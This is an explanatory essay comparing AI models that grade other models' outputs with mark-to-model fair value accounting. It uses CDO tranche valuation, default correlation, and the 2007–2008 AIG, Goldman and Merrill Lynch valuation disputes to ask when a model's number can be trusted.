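# AI models scoring other AI models, compared with mark-to-model accounting

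## Fair value, its three levels, and AI models as graders

Mark-to-model accounting means calculating an asset's value with a model because the asset has no usable market price. Banks valued many mortgage-related securities this way before and during the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and many of the values turned out to be far from what the securities could sell for. AI developers do something similar when they use one AI model to score another's output, often because people are too slow and no automatic test exists. They use the scores to train and evaluate models. Accountants, auditors and regulators have long had to decide when to trust a model's number. Whether their answers are useful for AI depends on how similar AI scores are to asset values calculated this way.

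### Fair value

A bank that owns a bond could report it at historical cost, which is what the bank paid, with some later adjustments, or at fair value, which is roughly what the bond would bring today. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the accounting rules for US companies, defines fair value in *Statement of Financial Accounting Standards No. 157 Fair Value Measurements* (2006) as the price that a holder would receive for an asset in an orderly sale between market participants on the measurement date. IASB's *IFRS 13 Fair Value Measurement* (2011), the international counterpart, has the same definition.

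Fair value is an exit price, which is what a seller would get, rather than the entry price that a buyer paid. The two are usually, but not always, equal on the day of purchase. Suppose a bank buys a bond for $80 from a fund that has to raise cash by evening, and other dealers would pay $90 for it. The bond's fair value is $90, because the fund sold under duress and fair value assumes an orderly sale, with time for the usual marketing. For the same reason, a bank does not have to value its own holdings as if it had to sell them in a hurry.

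The sale is also hypothetical, and the bank may have no plan to sell. Under the IASB rule, neither its intention to hold the asset nor its own opinion of the asset's worth affects the fair value. The value must rest on the assumptions of buyers who are independent of the bank, know the asset reasonably well, and are willing but not forced to trade. FASB calls fair value "a market-based measurement, not an entity-specific measurement". A bank that thinks the market undervalues mortgages must still use the market price, provided that sales at that price are orderly.

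Only some items on a balance sheet are recorded at fair value. *Did Fair-Value Accounting Contribute to the Financial Crisis?* (Laux and Leuz, 2009) describes the rules for US banks at the time. Banks recorded loans at historical cost if they meant to keep them, and wrote them down when borrowers looked unlikely to pay. They recorded securities held for trading at fair value and counted every change in that value as a gain or loss in income. Between 2004 and 2006, trading assets made up about 12 percent of the assets of large bank holding companies and 33 percent of those of large investment banks.

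### The three levels

Some fair values can be read directly from quoted prices, while others take a good deal of guesswork. To distinguish them, FASB ranks the inputs to a valuation, meaning the assumptions that go into it, in three levels. Observable inputs come from market data from independent sources, and unobservable inputs are the holder's own assumptions about what market participants would assume. The holder must use observable inputs as much as it can and unobservable inputs as little as it can.

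A share in a large listed company is a clear example of a Level 1 asset. Level 1 inputs are unadjusted quoted prices for the identical asset in an active market, where trades happen often enough to supply prices continuously. Goldman Sachs classifies "actively traded listed equities" as Level 1 in the *Fair Value Measurements* note to its accounts. The value of a holding is the price times the quantity, so if a share closes at $50 and the bank owns a million of them, the holding is worth $50 million. The bank may not mark it down, even if selling all the shares at once would lower the price.

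A bank might hold a corporate bond that trades only every few weeks. The last trade, at $96, is stale, and dealers' quotes disagree. The bank can value the bond using Level 2 inputs, which are observable inputs other than Level 1 prices, such as quotes for the same bond in an inactive market, prices of similar bonds in active markets, or market interest rates. If comparable bonds have lost a dollar since the last trade, the bank might value its own at $95. Matrix pricing, a common Level 2 method, values a bond by its relationship to other, better-quoted securities. The inputs must cover substantially the whole life of the contract, so interest rates quoted for only five years ahead can't support a Level 2 value for a thirty-year instrument. If the bank has to make a large adjustment of its own, the bond may drop to Level 3.

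The third asset is a tranche of a CDO that nobody is buying. A CDO, or collateralized debt obligation, is a security that pools bonds and pays its investors in order of seniority, and a tranche is one rank in that order. Most tranches were hard to sell from the start, according to an article the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published early in the crisis, because each had its own degree of protection against losses and the pool behind it differed from one deal to the next. The tranche has no quoted price, and there is no similar security whose price the holder could use. The holder has to estimate what the pool will pay, which requires, among other things, an assumption about how far defaults will coincide. That assumption can't be taken from market data, so it is an unobservable, or Level 3, input.

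Most valuations mix inputs from different levels. For example, the holder of the CDO tranche can look up interest rates but has to assume how defaults will cluster. Under FASB's rule, the whole value takes the level of its lowest-ranking significant input, so the tranche is Level 3 even if the rest of the calculation uses good market data. Deciding which inputs are significant takes judgment.

The levels matter to a reader of accounts because they track how much influence the bank's managers have over the number. Laux and Leuz describe little room for manipulation at Level 1, some discretion at Level 2 and considerable discretion at Level 3. A Level 3 value can still be careful and honest. At all three levels, the number is supposed to be an exit price, like the one the stock exchange supplies for the share.

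JPMorganChase's *Fair Value Measurement* (2026), a note to the bank's accounts for the first half of 2026, reports assets at fair value of $1,037 billion at Level 1, $1,808 billion at Level 2 and $30 billion at Level 3 at the end of June, before the bank offset derivatives against one another. Level 3 was about 1 percent of the total. Nearly all shares held for trading were Level 1 ($264.1 billion of $267.1 billion), and nearly all corporate bonds held for trading were Level 2 ($54.9 billion of $55.4 billion). The bank also had $76 billion of Level 3 liabilities, most of them debt whose payouts depend on something else, such as a share price.

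The same note lists the unobservable inputs. One of them, for credit derivatives, is credit correlation, which is related to the assumption about coinciding defaults in the CDO example. The bank used values from 27 to 79 percent. It says this range reflects the variety of the instruments, not its own uncertainty about any of them, so an outsider cannot read the range as a margin of error.

### Why anyone marks to model

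People in finance use "mark to model" a little loosely. The IMF article distinguished three techniques: mark to market for actively traded assets, mark to matrix for assets priced by reference to a related, more liquid asset, and mark to model for the least liquid assets, which included real estate, private equity and CDO tranches. Laux and Leuz use the term for any valuation that lacks a Level 1 price. Both usages include CDO tranches, the case of interest here. Strictly, the levels rank inputs rather than techniques, so the same present-value calculation, which converts future payments into a sum today, can be Level 2 or Level 3 depending on its inputs.

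Mark-to-model accounting exists because accounts are due even when nobody is trading. A company on a US stock exchange files financial statements every quarter, and if the accounting rules require fair value, it must report a figure even for an asset with no buyers. Zero would usually be wrong, since a tranche that nobody is bidding for this month may go on paying interest for years. Using the purchase price would avoid the need for a model, but that price may be long out of date.

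Buyers who doubt a pricing model, or the assumptions fed into it, will pay less for an asset whose value depends on it. FASB therefore requires a fair value to include a deduction for that risk whenever buyers would make one, even if the size of the deduction is hard to determine. Under the standard, which uses this as an example, a "mark-to-model" figure that omits the deduction is not a fair value.

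### Model graders

In AI, a grader is anything that scores a model's output. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, sorts graders into code, people and models. A model grader is any AI model that scores another model's output. OpenAI's *Graders*, documentation for a product the company is withdrawing, describes the usual arrangement as prompting a separate model to grade the outputs of the model being trained.

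The two main kinds of AI grader are reward models and LLM judges. Developers train a reward model on preference data, records of which of two answers people liked better, until it can give a new answer a numerical score. An LLM judge is a general language model, the kind behind a chatbot, that a developer prompts to score or compare outputs. It typically uses a rubric, a set of written criteria that may cover correctness, relevance and coherence, according to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026).

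Developers have good reason to prefer grading with code where it can do the job. A program can check whether an answer names the right city or whether a piece of software passes its tests, and it does so cheaply and with the same result each time. Anthropic notes that code-based grading can fail a valid answer for having an unexpected form, and that it is of little use for subjective tasks. For example, whether a research report is comprehensive depends on what the reader needs it for, and experts may disagree. OpenAI advised using a language model as judge "when code falls short".

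People can grade such work, and Anthropic calls their verdicts the gold standard, but human grading is slow and expensive. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which concerns an AI coach for dental hygiene, reports that the qualified graders are dental hygiene faculty and that it is rarely feasible for them to evaluate everything at the scale training requires. If an AI writes first drafts for the experts to review, they have less work but must still review every item. Commercial developers face the same limit. Descript, whose AI agent edits video, first graded the agent's work by hand, then moved to LLM graders, with criteria from its product team and periodic checks against human graders.

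A single task can call for more than one kind of grader. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an AI agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. Code can check the database to see whether the refund went through, while a language model uses a rubric to score whether the agent "showed empathy for customer's frustration". Like the CDO tranche, the refund case combines something anyone could look up with something somebody has to estimate. If a developer combined both parts into one score, that score would fall at the same level as the empathy estimate under FASB's lowest-input rule, as long as the estimate made up a significant part of it.

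### Two uses of the score

Developers use a grader's score in training and in measurement. One training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, the grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics with a known answer, a fixed rule can supply the score, or reward. *RRC* (2026), a paper on building better rewards, deals with open-ended conversation, where no such rule exists and a reward model has to supply the reward. The reward models in that work learned from 40,500 labeled preference examples. They could then score new answers without anyone labeling them, which makes the method attractive. Developers also use judges to review training data. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists this use separately as dataset construction, but this section treats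 it as part of training because the score again affects what the model learns.

A score used for measurement informs a decision without changing the model being scored, such as which of two models to buy, whether last week's change was an improvement, or whether a new model is fit to release. According to *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), setups with a single LLM judge are now common in public leaderboards and in developers' internal evaluations. Measurement is the use most like a bank's accounts, whose readers also act on numbers from a model. Training is harder to compare with accounting because it uses the score to change the model, whereas a bank's valuation of a bond does not alter the bond.

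Anthropic's safety testing uses AI graders on a large scale. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method as of April 2026, reports 2,300 sessions for each model tested, based on about 1,150 scenarios written by hand. An investigator model probes the model under test by playing the user and making up the results of the tested model's tools. A separate judge model then scores the behavior on roughly 30 dimensions, including honesty. If the judge scores every session on every dimension, it produces about 69,000 scores per model. Anthropic uses the results in its published safety assessments. For example, it used the audit to compare Claude Mythos 5.1 with another of its models in the system card, the document that reports a model's test results.

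### What could show a score to be wrong

When a model produces a number, an outside check is evidence from another source that could show the number is wrong. The listed share hardly needs one, since its value is itself a market price. For the CDO tranche, the check would be a sale or, failing that, the money the tranche pays out over the years. For the AI agent's refund, it is an entry in a database. For the agent's empathy, it might be the judgment of an experienced person or of the customer. The realized value is what the asset eventually sold for or paid out, or how well the output served its purpose in use.

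Developers and banks turn to models where outside checks are missing, which also makes the models' outputs hard to verify. If the tranche had had a buyer, the bank would have used the buyer's price, and if the dental faculty had had time to read everything, nobody would have needed an AI judge. Running the same model again does not help, because a second number based on the same assumptions can repeat the first one's mistake. But some outside evidence is usually available. A few tranches may sell even in a bad market, experts can grade a sample, and some loans in the pool will default or pay off within the year. Banks and AI developers both have to work out how much this partial or late evidence can establish about all the other numbers.

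A Level 3 value is an estimate of an exit price, which accounting rules define even if the sale is imaginary, while a score of 7 out of 10 for empathy is defined only by a rubric that two careful people could read differently. Anyone checking such a score from outside therefore has to establish what it was supposed to measure as well as whether the grader measured it correctly.

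## How a Level 3 value is calculated

To value a CDO tranche that nobody is buying, a bank forecasts what the pool of bonds will pay, estimates the losses, works out which tranches bear them, and discounts the remaining payments to their value today. Much of this is arithmetic on known contract terms. The result can still be badly wrong, because a tranche near the top loses money only when many bonds default at once, and the bank has to assume how likely that is.

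AIG (2008), an American insurer, described a real example in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AIG had sold credit default swaps on super-senior tranches, the parts of a CDO that bear losses last. In a credit default swap, the seller collects a regular fee and covers the buyer's losses if a security defaults. AIG valued each swap from the value of its tranche. If a tranche with a face value of $100 was worth $70, AIG assumed that another firm would want $30 to take over the contract.

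### The five steps

The bank first forecasts the pool's cash flows. The contracts give each bond's interest rate. Data services such as Bloomberg and Intex estimate how long each bond will last, which is uncertain because nobody knows how many homeowners will repay their mortgages early.

The bank then needs each bond's chance of default and its recovery rate, the share of the money that investors get back after a default. If the bond has a price, the bank can use it to calculate an implied chance of default. Suppose a bond promises $100 in a year, sells for $94 and would pay $40 after a default. A default would lose buyers $60, so, ignoring interest, the $6 discount implies a 10 percent chance of default. Part of that discount is what buyers charge for bearing the risk, so the implied chance is usually higher than the rate at which such bonds default.

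AIG got most of its prices from the managers of the CDOs, who relied largely on dealers. Where a manager had no price, AIG derived one from similar securities. In a market with hardly any trades, a dealer's price may be an estimate too. For a separate stress test, AIG started from the mortgages instead of prices. It assumed that 80 percent of the subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) made in 2006 and already 30 days late would default, and that each default would lose 60 percent of the loan. Lenders' records show which borrowers are late, but both percentages are assumptions.

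The third input is the default correlation, which measures how much bonds tend to default together. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) gives the formula for two identical bonds. If each defaults with probability p, and both default with probability q, the correlation is (q − p²) / (p(1 − p)). It is 0 if the defaults are independent and 1 if the bonds always default together. The default correlation is generally an unobservable input.

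Next, the bank assigns the losses to the tranches from the bottom up. The contracts fix the order, so the bank doesn't have to guess about the market at this step. But the contracts also contain triggers that divert cash to senior investors when the pool deteriorates. When AIG began to model these effects in its stress test, its estimate of possible losses rose by about $1.0 billion. Revised assumptions, mostly about defaults and the cost of each one, added about $1.4 billion more.

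Finally, the bank discounts the remaining payments. It can observe market interest rates, but not the extra return a buyer would demand for holding something so hard to sell. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia study of the subprime CDO market, avoided this problem by valuing each pool as if it were sold immediately and dividing the proceeds among the tranches. That left no later payments to discount. Where a CDO held tranches of other CDOs, the study had to value those other CDOs first.

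### Ten bonds and a correlation

A small example shows how much a tranche's value depends on the correlation between defaults. A pool holds ten bonds with a face value of $10 each. Each bond has a 10 percent chance of default and pays nothing if it defaults. A junior tranche bears the first $30 of losses, so the senior tranche, with a face value of $70, loses money only if four or more bonds default.

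If the defaults are independent, the chance of exactly k defaults is the number of ways to choose k bonds out of ten, times 0.1 to the power k, times 0.9 to the power 10 − k. That gives 34.9 percent for no defaults, 38.7 percent for one, 19.4 percent for two, 5.7 percent for three and about 1.3 percent for four or more. If only the assumed correlation changes, so that the bonds default all together or not at all, the chance that the senior tranche loses money is 10 percent.

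Real bonds are somewhere in between. Suppose the housing market has an 80 percent chance of doing well and a 20 percent chance of a slump. Each bond has a 5 percent chance of default if the market does well and a 30 percent chance in a slump. Each bond's average chance of default is still 10 percent, and defaults are independent within either state of the market. But the chance of four or more defaults is now 7.1 percent, more than five times the figure for independent bonds, even though the default correlation is only 0.11.

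| Assumption about defaults | Chance that the senior tranche loses money | Value of senior tranche | Value of junior tranche | Value of pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 1.3% | $69.85 | $20.15 | $90 |
| Linked through the housing market | 7.1% | $68.87 | $21.13 | $90 |
| All together | 10% | $63.00 | $27.00 | $90 |

These values are average payouts, before interest and discounting. The pool is worth $90 in every row because correlation does not affect its average payout, as Coval and colleagues also point out. Correlation only moves value between the tranches. A bank therefore reports a higher value for the senior tranche if it assumes a low correlation, and for the junior tranche if it assumes a high one.

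Past defaults may not reveal the correlation. In the housing example, a bank with data only from good years would see few defaults and no clustering, just as it would if the bonds were safe and independent. Large-scale subprime lending was recent, so lenders had little default history. The Swiss bank UBS based its risk measures on five years of "relatively positive growth", according to the article *UBS report lists failures in risk management*.

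AIG's model accounted for correlation by treating the pool as a set of identical, independent bonds. The number of bonds in that set was the pool's diversity score. The pool in the example would keep its ten independent bonds if its score were ten. With a score of five, it would become five bonds of $20 each. Two defaults would then be enough to cause a loss in the senior tranche, and the chance of at least two is 8.1 percent. AIG acknowledged that the method can understate losses on super-senior tranches when correlation is high, and that it doesn't account for correlation rising as defaults rise.

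AIG also tested other diversity scores and found that they made little difference by 2008, because bond prices had fallen so far that expected losses already reached the super-senior tranche in most deals. The correlation assumption had mattered more when the tranches still looked safe and banks were deciding whether to hold them.

### Why subprime bonds defaulted together

Most of the bonds in these pools were themselves tranches. A lender or bank would pool several thousand subprime mortgages and sell tranches of the pool, rated from AAA at the top to BBB and lower near the bottom. The BBB tranches were hard to sell, so Wall Street firms collected them from many mortgage pools and put them into CDOs. The firms argued that this spread the risk, and the rating agencies agreed, according to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission report (FCIC,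 2011). The agencies then rated most of the resulting CDO tranches AAA.

A low correlation was easier to defend for the early CDOs. Mortgage-related securities made up only 21 percent of those issued in 1999 and 2000, which also held assets such as aircraft leases. Some of the other assets did badly in the recession that followed, and CDO managers turned to mortgages. By 2006, Cordell and colleagues write, these CDOs were effectively subprime CDOs. The agencies still gave credit for diversification, but now for holding bonds from different issuers.

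That would have made sense if one bank's bonds had contained mortgages from the Northeast and another's mortgages from California. But the rating agencies also favored mortgage pools spread across the country, so the bonds were already diversified by region in much the same way. Sihan Shu worked at Paulson & Co., a hedge fund that bet against subprime mortgages. In FCIC's *The Madness*, another chapter of the report, Shu explains that each bond had a similar mix of loans from California, Florida and New York, so combining many of them left the mix unchanged. Buying from another issuer did little to protect a CDO against a national fall in house prices.

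The mortgages were also similar in age. Issuers pooled nearly all subprime loans soon after making them, so bonds issued around the same time contained loans from the same period, or vintage. Loans of one vintage tend to share lending standards. Their borrowers had bought at similar points in the housing market, and many would need to refinance at about the same time.

The same bonds also turned up in many CDOs. Cordell and colleagues traced 5,496 subprime bonds rated BBB and found that CDOs had bought or referenced them 36,901 times, an average of almost seven times each. $64 billion of BBB bonds thus became $140 billion of CDO collateral. Credit default swaps made this possible, because a CDO that sells a swap on a bond takes on the bond's risk without owning it, and any number of CDOs can sell swaps on the same bond.

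CDOs also bought one another's tranches, including between 58 and 74 percent, by value, of those rated from BBB to AA. If ten CDOs depend on the same bonds, a new CDO that holds a tranche of each is much less diversified than its ten holdings suggest. The agencies rated one deal at a time and had little opportunity to see how this overlap affected their correlation assumptions.

This left little margin for error. In early 2007, forecasters mostly expected subprime mortgage pools to lose 3 to 5 percent, and losses of about 8 percent would wipe out the BBB bonds. If the BBB bonds in a CDO all failed together, its senior tranche would fail too, however much protection the junior tranches gave it. Cordell and colleagues estimate that the CDOs in their study will eventually write off $420 billion of the $641 billion issued.

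Coval and colleagues simulated how repeated pooling magnifies a mistake. They built 40 CDOs of 100 bonds each, gave every bond a 5 percent chance of default over five years, and set the default correlation within each CDO at 0.20. They then pooled the middle tranches into a second-layer CDO, or CDO-squared. Doubling the bonds' default rate to 10 percent reduced the expected payoff of an ordinary CDO's senior tranche by only 0.01 percent. The same change halved the expected payoff of the CDO-squared's middle tranche, which had qualified for an AAA rating. Raising the correlation from 0.20 to 0.60 reduced that tranche's expected payoff by 25 percent. Subprime CDOs resembled the CDO-squared more than the ordinary CDO, because their bonds were already tranches of mortgage pools.

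Banks had access to some evidence about the correlation. Cordell and colleagues traced the shared bonds through identification numbers in the Intex database, which investment banks also used. A bank could have used that data to find that supposedly separate CDOs depended on the same bonds, though not to determine the right correlation.

### Ratings as inputs

An agency used a model to rate the mortgage bonds. When it rated a CDO that held those bonds, it often used its own ratings of them as inputs, and the CDO's rating could then feed into the rating of the next CDO. A mistake about house prices in the bond ratings could therefore affect every later rating. Coval and colleagues quote an investment firm's account of a call with the rating agency Fitch in March 2007. Fitch's model for subprime securities assumed that house prices would keep rising by a few percent a year. Asked what would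 happen if prices fell by 1 to 2 percent a year for an extended period, Fitch replied that its models would break down completely.

Banks then used the ratings in their own models. UBS kept about $50 billion of super-senior tranches. *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's investigation of the bank's losses, describes how the tranches' AAA ratings fed into UBS's risk measures. These measures showed almost no risk, so the tranches did not appear in important internal reports. UBS had treated an AAA rating on a CDO tranche like an AAA rating on a government bond, although losses can suddenly use up the protection below a CDO tranche.

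Some valuations relied on rating agencies' models, data or ratings. AIG used a model that a rating agency had developed to rate CDOs. It changed the model to use the bonds' market prices instead of default rates based on their ratings, which made the valuation less dependent on the agencies, but AIG still took its recovery rates from an agency's data. Cordell and colleagues could find no price or model for 710 securities, less than 3 percent of the assets they valued, so they took values for these from a table based on rating and type of asset.

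Even the bond prices partly depended on the ratings. CDO managers had become the main buyers of BBB mortgage bonds, and their bids pushed up the prices. One manager, Wing Chau, told the FCIC that he relied on the rating agencies. So during the boom, a bank that inferred default rates from these prices was partly relying on the ratings, even if it never used them directly.

A second agency's rating added little. Cordell and colleagues grouped AAA tranches by which agencies had rated them, and losses did not differ significantly among the three largest groups, which contained 94 percent of the rated tranches. This fits the view that the agencies used similar models. If their models share an assumption, their agreement is weak evidence that the assumption is right. The same problem arises when AI judges make the same mistakes.

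### What banks gained from a high value

A bank that valued its own tranches had reasons to prefer a high value. Gains on trading assets count as income, which affects bonuses. UBS could record the return on its super-senior tranches immediately, before anyone knew whether they would pay out in full. UBS later said its pay structure had provided "insufficient incentives to protect the UBS franchise long-term", Lanka Business Online reported.

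A high value also helped a bank meet its capital requirements. Regulators require banks to fund part of their assets with shareholders' money, which a write-down reduces. A high rating lowered the requirement itself. Banks had to hold only half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade securities, according to Coval and colleagues.

Banks that arranged CDOs earned fees on the amount they sold, but super-senior tranches paid little interest and were hard to sell. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept many of them, and toward the end of the boom the business depended on their willingness to do so. Citigroup had also promised to buy the short-term debt of some CDOs if nobody else would. Citigroup paid the traders who created these deals without regard to later losses. An internal document warned of a conflict of interest, because setting a low price on the promise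 would help the bank sell more deals and collect more fees.

Other firms in the chain had similar incentives. Issuers paid for their own ratings, and rating structured securities such as CDOs brought in 44 percent of Moody's revenue in 2006. *The Front Men of Wall Street* (Chernenko 2017) studied the managers who chose the securities for CDOs. It found that managers who specialized in CDOs, and had no other business to lose if their reputation suffered, bought low-quality securities from the bank arranging the deal. These securities performed significantly worse than others that had looked similar.

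AIG's accounts show how much a firm's own choices could affect a value. In December 2007, AIG told investors that its super-senior swaps had lost an estimated $1.5 billion in value. According to a 2010 summary of AIG's statements, one of the calculations behind that figure included two adjustments in AIG's favor, which together were nearly three times the reported loss. The larger, $3.6 billion, was for the difference in value between a swap and the bond it covered. The other, $732 million, was for structural protections in the CDOs.

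None of this proves that banks overvalued their tranches on purpose. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that UBS managers knowingly took incalculable risks just to earn bonuses, or that its risk controllers saw the danger and ignored it. UBS added to its super-senior holdings in the second quarter of 2007, which suggests that its managers believed they were safe. The results of Cordell and colleagues also suggest that dealers misjudged the risk. The four dealers whose CDOs did worst, including UBS and Citigroup, also lost heavily on CDOs themselves. CDOs from Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank, which were betting against subprime mortgages, did not do significantly worse than those from small dealers.

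But incentives can also affect how carefully people check a number they believe. UBS's traders, who found valuation work tedious and obstructive, pressed the bank's controllers daily for quick, favorable decisions. The commission concluded that the controllers tended to do this work as quickly and sparingly as possible, and that this may have made the bank's valuations less thorough.

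## How crisis valuations parted from sale prices

During the crisis, outside checks on a bank's CDO values were rare. They came when a bank sold a large holding, or when two firms couldn't agree on a value as their contract required. A slower check came later, as the tranches paid out or failed to. Most of this evidence suggests that banks and insurers valued their CDOs too high, but the sale prices were flawed too.

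### Merrill Lynch sells to Lone Star

On July 28, 2008, the investment bank Merrill Lynch agreed to sell super-senior CDO tranches with a face value of $30.6 billion to an affiliate of Lone Star Funds, a private-equity firm. The price was $6.7 billion, or 22 cents per dollar of face value. A month earlier, Merrill had valued the tranches on its books at $11.1 billion, or 36 cents per dollar, according to the press release quoted in *Merrill Announces Sale of ABS CDOs, More Dilution, $5.7 Billion in Write-Downs* (Calculated Risk, 2008). Merrill had already written off almost two-thirds of the face value by then, but as Laux and Leuz point out, the remaining book value was still 65 percent above the sale price. The sale cost Merrill another $4.4 billion.

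Merrill lent the buyer about 75 percent of Lone Star's $6.7 billion purchase price, or roughly $5.0 billion, and the buyer put up the other $1.7 billion. If the buyer didn't repay the loan, Merrill could claim only the tranches, which would be the buyer's only assets. Lone Star therefore risked about 5.5 cents per dollar of face value.

Suppose the tranches eventually paid $10 billion. Ignoring interest, Lone Star would repay the $5.0 billion loan and keep $5.0 billion, about three times what it put in. If they paid only $5 billion, Lone Star would lose its money and Merrill would get its loan back. If they paid $3 billion, Merrill would lose a further $2 billion. A day after welcoming the sale, analysts at Bank of America compared Lone Star's position to a call option, which gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy something at a set price. They wrote that Merrill had kept "most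 of the downside", according to a Bloomberg report that a reader posted under The Big Picture's *Actual Merrill CDO Sale* (2008).

Merrill's loan to the buyer makes the real price hard to state. The Big Picture, a finance blog, put it at 5.47 cents on the dollar by counting only the cash, which is too low because the loan was worth something. But 22 cents is probably too high, because the loan might not have been repaid. A buyer paying entirely in cash, with no loan to walk away from, would presumably have offered less than that.

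Merrill was also in a weak position to bargain. It had just reported a second-quarter loss of $4.7 billion and was selling $8.5 billion of new stock to raise capital, according to *Merrill raises yet more capital after Q2 losses* (2008). A seller with more time might have found a better offer, but to justify Merrill's June value, that offer would have had to be 14 cents per dollar higher, without a generous loan from Merrill. Merrill also held contracts with an insurer, XL Capital Assurance, that hedged some of its CDO losses. It had valued them at $1 billion but accepted $500 million to cancel them.

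The sale price also became evidence about tranches that nobody was selling, even though the seller was under pressure and the deal had a loan attached. Analysts at BNP Paribas thought the sale might become a benchmark, and they doubted that other banks had written off as much as Merrill had. A Deutsche Bank analyst expected Citigroup to write down its own CDOs by $8 billion that quarter.

### Goldman Sachs marks down first

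A year before the Merrill sale, AIG and Goldman Sachs were already arguing over what such tranches were worth. AIG had sold Goldman credit default swaps on them, and many of AIG's swaps required it to post collateral (money or securities held in case it failed to pay) when the insured tranches lost value. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2014) reports that for most of Goldman's swaps, AIG had to post collateral once the loss passed 4 percent, as long as AIG's trading unit kept its AA rating. The two firms therefore had to value securities that hardly traded.

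In late July 2007, Goldman sharply cut its values for CDO securities, for reasons given in an internal email thread, *RE: $2bn margin call with AIG Financial Products* (Ash, 2007). Nicolas Friedman, who worked in credit risk at Goldman, described "a massive remarking" ahead of all other dealers. Some securities went from about 6 points below face value to 20 to 25 points below. Goldman's traders thought the old values were stale because there had been too little trading to force anyone to update them. The change did not follow from any market move that day. On July 27, Goldman asked AIG for $1.81 billion, while AIG's own valuation put the figure at $64 million.

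Goldman soon lowered its demand by a third, to $1.2 billion. According to the FCIC's *AIG/Goldman Sachs Collateral Call Timeline* (2010), Goldman did so after realizing it should have used the midpoint between buying and selling prices instead of bid prices, which are what a dealer would pay. Buying and selling prices can be far apart in a market with few trades. AIG posted $450 million on August 10, with a letter recording that the two firms still disagreed.

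By November, AIG had a list of values from its own model, Goldman and other dealers. These four examples are in dollars per $100 of face value:

| CDO | Goldman Sachs | Another dealer | AIG's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duke Funding | 70 | 85 (Merrill Lynch) | 99.81 |
| Ischus CDO II | 55 | 90 (Credit Suisse) | 99.92 |
| Altius II Funding | 87.50 | 85 (Credit Suisse) | 100 |
| Sherwood Funding | 60 | 90 (Morgan Stanley) | 100 |

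AIG had reason to object that Goldman's values were unusually low, since other dealers' values were well above them in three of the four cases. But AIG's model gave higher values than every dealer in all four. The other dealers' figures weren't strong evidence either. According to the timeline, Merrill's estimates that August did not represent actual bids or offers, so comparing them with Goldman's meant comparing two firms' opinions.

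Both sides stood to gain from their own valuations. A low value entitled Goldman to more collateral, and Goldman was also betting against subprime mortgages. Andrew Forster, an executive at AIG's trading unit, had heard rumors that Goldman was marking down assets it didn't own to hurt its competitors, though he acknowledged that the rumors might be rubbish. David Lehman (2010), a Goldman trader, later testified that the bank had based its prices on the best market information available to it as a dealer.

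AIG stood to lose cash and report a large loss. On July 30, 2007, Forster told a colleague that Goldman's prices were ridiculous, but that the true value could be anywhere from 80 to 95. He would not buy such bonds at 90 because they might fall further, and because AIG's accountants would expect it to value its existing positions at the price it paid. He said that being unable to mark those positions "saves us having this enormous mark to market". AIG therefore had a reason to avoid a trade, which would have supplied some of the outside evidence it said was missing.

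Some of the other claims against AIG were linked to Goldman's. The French bank Société Générale based a request for collateral on a Goldman price, and it held back a later claim after AIG said it would dispute that one. Business Insider reported that Joseph Cassano, who ran AIG's trading unit, saw Goldman's changing demands as a sign that "no one could get a handle on the market".

Other dealers later lowered their values too. At the end of 2007, Goldman held 89 percent of the collateral that AIG had posted on its CDO swaps, although only about 27 percent of those swaps were with Goldman. By the end of July 2008, AIG's trading partners were demanding $19.3 billion in collateral, 43 percent of it for Goldman. Goldman and AIG had agreed in June to use third-party prices to narrow their dispute. This raised AIG's collateral by about $485 million, so the outside prices supported at least part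 of Goldman's claim.

### AIG's December estimate

The dispute was still going on when Cassano presented AIG's $1.5 billion loss estimate to investors on December 5, 2007. AIG explained the figure two months later, in a filing reproduced in the 2010 summary of AIG's statements. AIG's model had estimated the loss at $5,964 million, using prices for the bonds in the CDOs. AIG subtracted $732 million for cash that the CDOs could divert to senior investors, which left $5,232 million. Subtracting another $3,628 million for the gap between swap and bond values, which AIG called negative basis, left $1,604 million.

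AIG had a reason for the negative basis adjustment. Buying a bond takes cash, which was scarce in late 2007, while selling a swap on it does not. Bond prices could therefore be lower than swap prices implied, and AIG had sold swaps. But in its February filing, AIG conceded that it could not measure the difference reliably and dropped the adjustment from its year-end accounts. Its auditor had also found a material weakness in how AIG oversaw these valuations. AIG's share price fell 11.7 percent after the filing. By the end of February, AIG was reporting an $11.1 billion loss on the swaps.

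AIG also made a second calculation for the same date. It used the same model with general market data for such bonds, updated for changes in the ABX, a group of subprime indices. The loss came to $2,551 million before any adjustment and $1,687 million after allowing for the diverted cash. The two methods' results were $3.4 billion apart before adjustments, and they ended up within $83 million of each other only because of an adjustment that AIG soon abandoned.

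Goldman's values had implied a much larger loss. On November 29, AIG's executives and auditors discussed how using them could cost AIG $5 billion that quarter. Without the negative basis adjustment, AIG's own model produced almost the same loss, $4.9 billion since the end of September. Executives at AIG's head office later said they did not learn of the adjustment until late January or February. Cassano said he had told them before the December presentation, and several documents support his account. Investors heard nothing about the adjustment in December.

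### More assets at Level 3

The disputes at Merrill and AIG concerned assets that banks were increasingly valuing with their own assumptions. Laux and Leuz found that US bank holding companies used Level 1 prices for 34 percent of the assets they reported at fair value in early 2007, but only 19 percent two years later. Much of the shift was to Level 2, but the Level 3 share also rose, from about 9 to 13 percent. At investment banks it reached 14 percent.

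Sales and purchases also affect those shares, so transfers between the levels give a better idea of the change. By the first quarter of 2008, the assets that bank holding companies had moved into Level 3 equaled more than 80 percent of their Level 3 holdings a year earlier. For investment banks, the figure was more than 40 percent. Citigroup alone transferred $53 billion between the third quarter of 2007 and the first quarter of 2008. Most mortgage-related assets had never been at Level 1, and by late 2008 JPMorgan held most of its CDOs and similar securities at Level 3.

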